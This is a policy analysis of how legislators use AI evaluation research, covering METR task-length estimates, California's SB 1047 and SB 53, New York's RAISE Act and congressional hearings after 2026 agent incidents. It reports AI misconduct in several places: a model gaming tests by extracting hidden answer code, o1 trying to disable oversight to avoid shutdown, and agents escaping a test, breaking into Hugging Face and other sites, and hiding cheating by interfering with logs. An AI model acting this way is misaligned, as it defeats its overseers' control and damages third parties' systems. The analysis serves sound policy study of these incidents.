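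An outdated figure for the length of task that models can complete alone can make a clause pointless. If drafters chose a duty because models could work alone only on short tasks, that reason may no longer hold by the time of the vote. An Office of Technology Assessment study that took 18 to 24 months and quoted a figure from its first day of work would have understated the length by a factor of 23 to 64 when it was published. Legislators would not misjudge risk by the same factor, because a model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous.

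Figures for old models also change. METR's new tests lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the one for GPT-5 from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Two senators could quote different numbers for GPT-5 and both be citing real METR estimates. The FAQ on METR's website still gave the older figure after the change.

METR estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time, but it calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. The estimate requires plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and the newest models complete most of the tasks in METR's set. Above 16 hours, estimates are guesswork, and small statistical choices change them a lot. The set's roughly 230 tasks also come from only about 80 families of similar tasks, according to a METR technical note (2026), so they provide less separate evidence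 than 230 unrelated tasks would.

Cheating makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model that METR had run in the same standard set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depends on how METR counts those attempts:

- As failures, which is METR's usual practice: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
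- Left out altogether: 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- As successes: more than 270 hours.

METR does not endorse any of these figures as a measure of what the model can do. A supporter of regulation could still quote 270 hours and an opponent 11 hours, and both could truthfully cite METR. Anyone who quotes a time horizon in a bill's findings should at least give the model, the date and the range.

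Reports that summarise research go out of date even faster, because the work they summarise is already old. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and by October its leaders were publishing an extra update because a yearly report could not keep up. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The best systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of the year and about 25% by the time of the update.

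### Compared with the climate panel and the National Academies

Legislators have long used two other sources of expert advice, the UN's climate panel (the IPCC) and the US National Academies. Both are slower than any AI evaluator but have stronger procedures.

| Body | Peer review | Stated consensus | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Several rounds of outside review | Yes, with fixed terms for likelihood | Created by governments, which approve its summaries line by line |
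| National Academies | Outside reviewers for each report | Yes, and members may dissent | Charter from Congress, 1863 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Outside reviewers, but cited work need not be peer-reviewed | Describes existing agreement | Backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, with no legal powers |
| EU scientific panel | Not required for an alert | Advice from its members | Set up by the AI Act |
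| METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI | Varies by publication | One organisation's view | None |

The IPCC asks governments and organisations to nominate experts, then chooses authors for their knowledge and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors do not vote, and if they cannot agree, they describe the competing interpretations. In 2010 the UN had an outside body of science academies review the process. Bommasani considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best summary of the evidence on AI, but its writers record existing agreement and have neither the time nor the mandate to create it. They choose sources by their own judgement of originality, impact and openness about methods. This is probably unavoidable in a field that publishes so much as preprints, but it means that a legislator relies more on the writers' judgement than she would with an IPCC report.

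Like METR, the National Academies are private nonprofits that advise the public. The law generally requires the Academies to publish committee members' names and biographies for comment before a federal agency can use the committee's advice. They must also exclude people with conflicts of interest unless the conflict is unavoidable and disclosed. METR has similar rules, but it wrote them itself and can change them at any time. Formal procedure doesn't guarantee trust, though. In the survey by Furnas and colleagues, far fewer Republican than Democratic elites rated the Academies highly.

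A panel modeled on the IPCC would also be slow. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, about one every six years, and a six-year cycle ending in 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT existed. A slow panel could still help with questions whose answers change slowly, such as which kinds of test give trustworthy results or how to report uncertainty. Legislators would then get the latest numbers from METR or AISI and could use the panel's conclusions to decide how much weight to give them.

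Of these bodies, only the EU's scientific panel is backed by a regulator that can act when a developer refuses access. After an alert from the panel, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself, and fine the developer if it refuses access. An American evaluator that is refused access can only say so publicly, and only if its contract allows that. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026.

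### What can a legislator check?

| Evidence | What she can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI tests | The published method, and the officials' answers at a hearing | Secret results, and tests on unreleased models |
| METR and Apollo Research tests on unreleased models | The terms of access, where the evaluator publishes them | The raw data, and whatever the company removed |
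| Epoch AI's trends | The public data and the calculations | Estimates of figures that companies keep private |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Whether the cited sources support the text | The choice of sources |
| EU scientific panel alerts | Whether the panel and the Commission followed the law | Confidential documents from the developer |
| University tests on downloadable models | Nearly everything, if a second team repeats the work | That the test resembles real use |
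| System cards | Whether the public model behaves as described | Tests that the company ran and left out |

In practice, a legislator would ask someone else to check a result, probably a committee's staff or a second laboratory. The easiest results to check concern downloadable models, which are often not the most capable ones. For the models that worry legislators most, the evidence usually comes from the developer or from someone the developer gave access to. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on private evidence, and METR tried to mark where its own conclusions did too. Readers can use those marks to tell which conclusions are open to challenge and which they have to take on trust.

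Agreement between several of these bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks. AISI funds and partners with METR, and METR advises the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* cites work by the same small group, and much of that work depends on access to the same few companies. A senator who hears the same warning from all four may think she has four independent opinions, when all of them could be based on a single set of tests. Her staff can check this by finding out who ran the tests and on which model.

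## How was research used in the state laws on frontier AI?

State legislatures began regulating AI before most of today's testing organisations existed. They considered about 150 bills between 2019 and 2022, many of them about government uses of AI such as policing. Jacobson and colleagues studied this period through a survey of legislators and four case histories from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

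Researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded (about 2%), none of them in California. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. This is only weak evidence that the parties agree, because a sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans would miss a real gap of 15 percentage points more often than not.

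The survey also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. On AI in general, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social issues and third on security and competitiveness.

Two Colorado bills suggest that legislators' willingness to listen to academics might help a bill win votes from both parties. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on how insurers use AI to set prices. Civil rights and consumer groups supported it, the insurance industry opposed it or wanted major changes, and no academics testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in policing and schools, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans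 voted for it. But the 2021 debate was about racial discrimination by private firms, while the 2022 bill mostly restricted what public bodies could buy, so some Republicans might have supported the second bill even without the academics' testimony.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan:

- The definition of the problem. Idaho legislators disagreed about whether software that assesses defendants before trial is racially biased, but agreed that the public should be able to inspect it.
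- The policy tool. In Illinois both parties accepted a duty to tell job applicants that AI would assess their interviews. Some Republicans objected two years later, when a bill made employers report applicants' race.
- The people who take part. Academics can reassure both parties, while a contest between industry and civil rights groups tends to divide them.
- The area of policy. Facial recognition caused less division as an issue about schools and policing than it might have done as one about policing alone.

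The study covered only bills that became law, so it could not have found one killed by a partisan dispute. Its Idaho case also gives reason not to overstate the influence of research. The bill's sponsor removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the remaining transparency rule passed unanimously. A trade association for bail insurers had helped draft the bill, and its members stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more defendants without bail. The association's director told legislators to leave the question of bias to academics and require transparency in the meantime. California later reached a similar compromise on frontier AI.

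### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

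Both sides relied heavily on the authority of scientists. Senator Scott Wiener's office defended the evidence behind SB 1047 by pointing out that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped write it, and that developers themselves acknowledged the risks. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists among the critics Meta's chief AI scientist and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who feared the bill would harm universities, small firms and open-source developers. Legislators could quote an eminent scientist in support of either vote, as Sarewitz would have expected.

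Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California law on the subject "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning a study of how AI is improving and where that might lead. He cited no completed study himself, but mentioned guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing and risk analyses that state agencies had not yet finished.

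His most specific objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is plausible, but he gave no evidence for it either.

On the same day, Newsom asked Li, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes to lead a study of the subject. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the group would provide the "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" that he had found missing. This fits what Weiss calls tactical use, because promising a study let Newsom reject the bill without rejecting regulation.

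But the governor also wrote in his veto message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener used this the following year, when he told a committee that the governor had been "very, very clear" that the risks were real, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

The group was not an obvious ally of Wiener's. Newsom had chosen its leaders, and one of them, Li, had opposed SB 1047. She had also founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers suggests that a recommendation for new rules would be more persuasive from this group than from a group of the bill's supporters.

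### The report Newsom asked for

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, five months before the group's final report. The first version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was little more than a statement of intent, promising safeguards that "may include" the group's findings. Wiener could not yet have known those findings, so the mention relied on the group's authority rather than its evidence. The next version, in February, mainly protected whistleblowers. It contained no reporting or audit duties, which disappointed some supporters of SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

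The group published a draft in March, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill. They began by arguing that legislators can use evidence from simulations, tests and the history of other technologies, as well as from harm that has already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

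They then used that history to argue for transparency. Tobacco and oil companies had known more about their products' dangers than the public did, and independent checks might have led to better policy. The report did not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, and it noted that many had already published safety plans. But it found that AI developers disclosed little. On a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 34% for information about training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for their models' effects after release. Bommasani had helped create that index, so citing it was an example of the self-citation that Tran and colleagues found among organisations that comment on AI rules.

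Bommasani and colleagues inferred from the history of seat belts that a safety rule need not hold back a technology if it leaves the product's main function alone. In 1984, most Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, yet the belts save thousands of lives a year and did not stop cars from being useful. The comparison supports a modest rule, such as requiring developers to publish a safety plan, better than a strict one. A ban on releasing a model, for example, would interfere with its main function.

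From these arguments they derived a policy of "trust but verify". Their main recommendations were that:

- developers should publish more about their data, security, safety practices and testing
- outside researchers should have legal protection when they test models for risks
- whistleblowers should have clear protection
- developers should have to report serious incidents, while users could do so voluntarily
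- thresholds should match a law's purpose and change with the technology

Newsom had asked for a forecast. The report contains little analysis of AI's trajectory, but it does contain a good argument for acting without a forecast. A short section describes how models had improved since the veto. In one test, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. For a broader view, the group relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, whose experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely fast.

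Much of the new evidence also came from the companies. Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the report's statement that developers' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories." This statement summarised what the developers had published about themselves, though a reader might take it as an independent finding. The group's contribution was to collect these admissions and attach the names of respected academics to them.

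### What entered the bill, and what left it

Three weeks after the report, Wiener amended SB 53 to require safety protocols, a public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in July that the bill "seeks to implement" the group's recommendations. The committee then added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

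By September the bill had shrunk further. Another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns".

| The group's advice | SB 53 in mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices | Full plan from developers with revenue above $100 million | Full plan from developers with revenue above $500 million |
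| Disclose outside testers' access, independence and any limits on what they can reveal | All three | Only the extent of testers' involvement |
| Make more use of outside assessments | Annual audits from 2030 | No audit duty |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider including contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks |
| Require developers to report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | Same deadlines, fewer kinds of incident |
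| Reveal risks from models used in-house | Public assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |

Both versions apply only to developers above California's computing threshold. The signed law also lacks the legal protection for outside researchers that the group had recommended. Some of the September changes weakened the bill, but at least one strengthened it. The July version defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the September version lowered that number to 50.

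The report's likely influence is clearest in the July text. The group wanted the public to know how much time and access a tester had, whether it was independent of the developer, and whether it could speak freely, and the bill required developers to disclose these details. The group had also advised legislators to consider how early a developer can tell that a threshold applies to it, how hard the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The bill required the attorney general to weigh the same three points when updating the definition of a large developer, and it used the group's phrase "external verifiability".

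A clause on deception in SB 53 may also reflect test results. The group described an experiment in which OpenAI's o1, led to believe that its operators would shut it down, tried to disable their oversight in 5% of runs. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The clause remained after the September cuts, with an added condition that the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The drafters may have taken the idea from the report or directly from the researchers. Either would resemble how Senator Cruz's staff in the invented senate used the laboratory's 12 runs to improve their definition of an incident.

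The report influenced other provisions less than legislators suggested. Wiener had proposed safety protocols and audits in 2024, and his whistleblower clauses date from February 2025, before the group had published even a draft. Committee staff also listed an exemption for developers with revenue below $100 million among the amendments they said incorporated the group's recommendations. But the group had called thresholds based on company size generally undesirable, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. It accepted such exemptions when legislators specifically want to protect start-ups, which was the committee's stated reason, but this was not its main advice on thresholds.

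### Did the report or the lighter duties make the difference?

The differences between the bills could explain why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, even without the report. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability, prevented them from releasing some models and created a new regulator. SB 53 did none of these things. It mostly required developers to describe what they were already doing, and Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The September amendments reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

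Opposition to SB 53 was also milder. In 2024, even Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, echoed the concern that Wiener's earlier bill would hold back innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. In 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the state chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators made further changes. Companies accept a rule more easily when compliance costs them little, as DuPont did with CFCs.

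Newsom's objections also support this explanation. He rejected SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. But SB 53 also covers only models trained with a great deal of computing power, and developers below its revenue threshold do not have to publish a full safety plan. If narrow coverage had been the decisive objection in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

The state Senate had already passed the version without safety protocols by 37 votes to 0 when Wiener expanded the bill in July. He could have left it alone if he only wanted an easy victory, so lighter duties do not explain the expansion. The added duties made the bill more controversial, and Plural Policy records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. The report is a good explanation for the timing of the expansion, but the US Senate had also rejected the proposed moratorium on state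 AI laws on 1 July, which gave Wiener less reason to fear that Congress would override the bill.

The report therefore changed the law, but it probably mattered more for the authority it gave it. It gave Wiener a reason to restore milder versions of duties he already favoured, which is strategic use. It also supplied some of the details of those duties, which Whiteman would call elaborative use. Industry opposition then removed many of the details that most clearly came from the report, including the disclosure of testers' working conditions and the attorney general's power to update the law.

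Kingdon described how members of Congress need an explanation for their votes, and the report gave Newsom one for signing SB 53. He had demanded scientific evidence in 2024, and in 2025 he could say that scientists had recommended the bill's approach. The California Governor's Office described the law as responsive to the report in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The group's leaders were more careful, and wrote that it "moves us towards" their principles. Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 again even with the report in hand. He might have signed SB 53 without any report, but he would have found it harder to reconcile that decision with his earlier demand for evidence.

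The law itself also credits the group. Its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe the group's principles as "sound", although the legislature had just declined to adopt several of them.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, a few days before the California group published its final report. The bill went further than SB 53 by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped that prohibition and adopted much of California's approach, including the $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial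 Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The sponsor's memorandum made the case for the bill before legislators voted, so any research in it supports the June 2025 text and cannot explain later changes. Hochul and the sponsors negotiated the final terms months later, and she presented the result as a common standard with California. Her justification is based on consistency between states and does not depend on research about AI risk.

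Research may still have influenced New York's law indirectly. When New York's negotiators borrowed from SB 53, they also borrowed whatever the California group had contributed to it, even if they never read the group's report. A count of citations in New York's documents would miss this influence. Copying a law also copies its omissions, so a state that starts from SB 53 starts without the audits that California's legislators removed.

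Illinois's SB 315 came in 2026, when the California and New York laws were both available as models. Bommasani and colleagues had noted in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that required annual outside audits. Whether a draft of SB 315 requires audits is therefore a useful clue to its sources. A drafter who worked mainly from California's law would have found no audit requirement to copy, whereas one who started from the California report or the earlier Illinois proposal would have had a reason to include one. The comparison needs to cover successive drafts, because the late removal of a clause is better evidence of bargaining than of what the drafters read.

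In California, two further measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. This resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark proposed in 2019, in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them. The resemblance suggests conceptual use of their work but doesn't prove it, since governments have long relied on private certifiers in other industries. AB 1405 began as a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let the public report auditors' misconduct.

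People who commented on the California group's draft had warned that outside evaluation was immature and lacked common standards, a weakness both proposals address. Committee staff had the same concern when they delayed SB 53's audits until 2030. A state register would help legislators see who had checked a model, but it would not make the auditor independent. If developers can choose among certifiers, they have a reason to choose a lenient one, particularly when a certificate protects them in court. The California group had warned that policy must get auditors' incentives right as well as developers'.

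### Which claims rested on which studies?

The table covers the measures with the clearest public record of what people relied on. The last column is a judgement based on timing and text.

| Measure | Claim for or against it | Research cited | Who produced it | Likeliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado facial recognition bill, 2022 | For: the technology can be inaccurate and biased | Testimony from six witnesses | Academics | Strategic |
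| SB 1047, 2024 | For: the risks are real and growing quickly | Developers' own statements | AI companies | Strategic |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Against: the bill lacks an empirical basis | No completed study | Nobody yet | Tactical |
| SB 53, January 2025 | For: the state needs safeguards | The California report, before it existed | Academics chosen by the governor | Legitimising |
| SB 53, July 2025 | For: waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared | *International AI Safety Report* | 96 experts, with British government support | Strategic, perhaps conceptual |
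| SB 53, July 2025 | For: developers should undergo outside audits | The California report | Academics chosen by the governor | Elaborative |
| RAISE Act amendments | For: large states should have similar rules | None directly, but California's law drew on a report | California's legislature | Indirect |

Very little of this research comes from independent laboratories testing particular models. Such tests entered California's debate mainly through other people's summaries. The experiment with o1, for example, built on work by Apollo Research, appeared in OpenAI's system card, and reached legislators in the California report. Each summary made the result easier to use, but a legislator who read only the California report would not have known the exact test conditions.

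### Laws that will produce their own evidence

SB 53 should give later legislators more evidence. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports. The state's technology department must review new evidence every year and recommend whether to change the law's definitions. New York's oversight office is also due to publish annual reports.

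Developers' public statements should become slightly more reliable too. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This adds a direct penalty for exaggerating, which advisers in the Crawford-Sobel model don't face. But a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a full safety plan, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

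The evidence will have large gaps. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control, broke into another company's computers and caused $5 million of damage without injuring anyone, the July text would have required the developer to report it, because its definition of an incident included loss of control that damaged property. The signed law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer might still have to report the break-in under the deception clause, but only if the agent had also deceived the developer and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The narrower definition makes the law cheaper to follow, but it also hides some of the near misses that legislators could learn most from.

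Legislators will not see everything that developers report. The public summaries of incidents must be anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether five incidents happened at five companies or one. Developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use in-house. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Senator Adams, who wanted to know whether danger begins before a model goes on sale, would still have to ask a state official or rely on a body such as METR.

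Once New York's law is in force, the same event may appear in both states' figures. Legislators who add the figures together could count it twice. If they compare the figures, they might conclude that New York has more dangerous AI simply because its rules cover different incidents or its reports arrive sooner.

A summary that lists no incidents would be especially easy to misuse. Bommasani and colleagues warned that people often fail to report adverse events even when the law requires it. Suppose ten reportable incidents occur in a year and companies report each one with a probability of 10%. The chance that the state receives no reports is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An opponent of regulation could truthfully tell the chamber that the state had recorded no incidents, and a supporter could reply that companies had failed to report them. To settle the dispute, the legislature would need someone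 to inspect the companies' records, a job for the auditors that SB 53 no longer requires.

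## How has Congress used independent findings since the AI incidents of 2026?

By July 2026 Congress had discussed frontier AI for three years without passing a law on it, and members had rarely based their arguments on results from outside testers. At the Senate's private AI Insight Forums in 2023, senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. In the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, supporters mostly cited the number of state bills and the race with China, while opponents cited the children and performers whom some state laws protected. At a House roundtable described in an article republished by Rep. Min's office, members raised concerns that research on loss of control did little to address. One Republican asked about AI-made pornography, another feared that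 a model might block a military strike on moral grounds, and a Democrat raised AI's energy use.

On 4 June 2026 a House cybersecurity subcommittee heard from Google, an association of frontier developers, a security start-up and a civil liberties group. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, spent much of his opening statement on Chinese models (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also praised a new executive order from President Trump that set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. The head of the start-up, citing Anthropic's own data, said that only 6% of the 1,500 software flaws the company had disclosed with its Mythos model had a fix.

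### The break-in and the people who investigated it

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its security tests had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's own report came out on 26 August, alongside the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR then began investigating Anthropic, whose Claude models had also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR needs developers' permission to see this kind of evidence.

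Other investigators worked without permission. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and The Next Web reports that no monitoring system detected it. Two outside researchers found the activity by searching the internet. In September, six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. He scheduled three speakers, none from an AI developer: the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

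### Eight senators and one account of the facts

A Senate homeland security subcommittee held the main public hearing on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists Chris Painter, METR's president, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as the first two witnesses. The others were a law professor, an executive from an industrial security firm and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. None of them worked for a frontier developer, though the chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, said that he had invited OpenAI's Sam Altman and that Altman had declined.

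Painter (2026) argued in his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, he told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Liu also reports that Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious plan to cheat and said the agents spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

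In the published accounts of the hearing, senators disagreed about what to do, but none disputed Painter's figures. Nor do the accounts show any senator replying that 93% of the agents took no part in the break-in. A critic of regulation could have made that argument, much as Senator Dean emphasized the 88 harmless runs in the invented senate.

Hawley treated the break-in as a case of a faulty product. He wants developers who design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly to pay for the damage they cause. MeriTalk reports that he told the hearing he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. His remedy doesn't depend on the answer, because a court would look at damage that had already happened.

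Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that policymakers can't tell how many such incidents occur, because companies may never report many of them. He wanted mandatory rules instead of voluntary commitments. Of the senators' conclusions, his follows most directly from the investigation, which described agents trying to conceal their actions.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, urged support for a bill he and Hawley had already written that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. The day before the hearing, leading developers had signed a White House accord on safety that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

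Joni Ernst, a Republican, accepted that AI was causing fear and favoured stronger safeguards, but not a slowdown. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Her fellow Republican Rick Scott repeatedly made the same point about competition, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Painter's evidence about OpenAI could not settle how China would act, because it did not cover China.

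The witnesses also proposed several remedies. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators backed him. Ashley Moody, a Republican, also asked about incident reporting. Hobbhahn wanted evaluators to work inside companies throughout development. Paul Ohm, the law professor, recommended strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove recklessness. Kurt Gaudette, of the security firm Dragos, described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. His example supports spending on ordinary security whatever Congress decides about frontier models.

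No account of the hearing mentions a senator announcing a change of position, and the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley had announced his liability bill the day before, so the testimony cannot have prompted it, although METR's August report might have. Hearings are a poor place to look for persuasion because members usually arrive with their questions and remedies prepared.

### What the sponsors of each bill cite

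Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) covered two House bills that appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let federal officials order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* covers several other pending bills. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes a later plan from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. NIST, which appears in the table, is the Commerce Department's standards agency.

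| Proposal | Main requirement | What sponsors cite |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Audits, incident reports, and a federal power to restrict a model | No particular study in the press coverage |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown, and a federal power to order its use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, D, and Lawler, R) | NIST guidelines for finding and controlling agents | The Hugging Face incident |
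| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced models | "Rogue AI agent swarms" |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Drafts reportedly make developers responsible for reducing harm | No published text |
| Cantwell's framework | Binding NIST standards, continuous testing, audits and incident reports | OpenAI's disclosure, in a July hearing |

Most of these sponsors rely on the event itself, which they could have learned about from OpenAI or the newspapers. Rep. Lieu is typical. His office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) three weeks before METR's findings, and in it he used "recent disclosures" to argue that the agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

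That fact only partly supports his bill. A shutdown order can stop an attack once somebody has noticed it, but the agents had days to act, and outsiders discovered the German wiki incident long after it began. Better monitoring and mandatory reporting would have to come first. Painter also told senators that agents work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies use other AI systems to watch them.

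Before OpenAI's disclosure, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. Afterwards he said that the incident was "precisely why we need secure testing", which is a clear case of strategic use. The evidence also fits his proposal poorly, because the agents escaped during a company's own test and a check just before release would have come too late. His argument is stronger if the government also supervises companies' tests, and he did call for agencies to see the whole process.

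The Frontier Act fits the incident better. Under the act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Hawley's approach has a different problem, which is that it gives developers a reason not to invite METR to evaluate them. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crime and failed to build reasonable safeguards, and a critical METR report would be useful evidence of what the company knew. That risk would also give a developer a reason to act on any report it received. Congress could remove the incentive to avoid outside evaluation by making it compulsory, as Cantwell's framework would.

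Making evaluation compulsory doesn't settle who counts as independent. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluator with access comparable to an employee's, although the two already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the developer. A law that requires independence without defining it would leave the regulator or the courts to decide whether such ties are acceptable.

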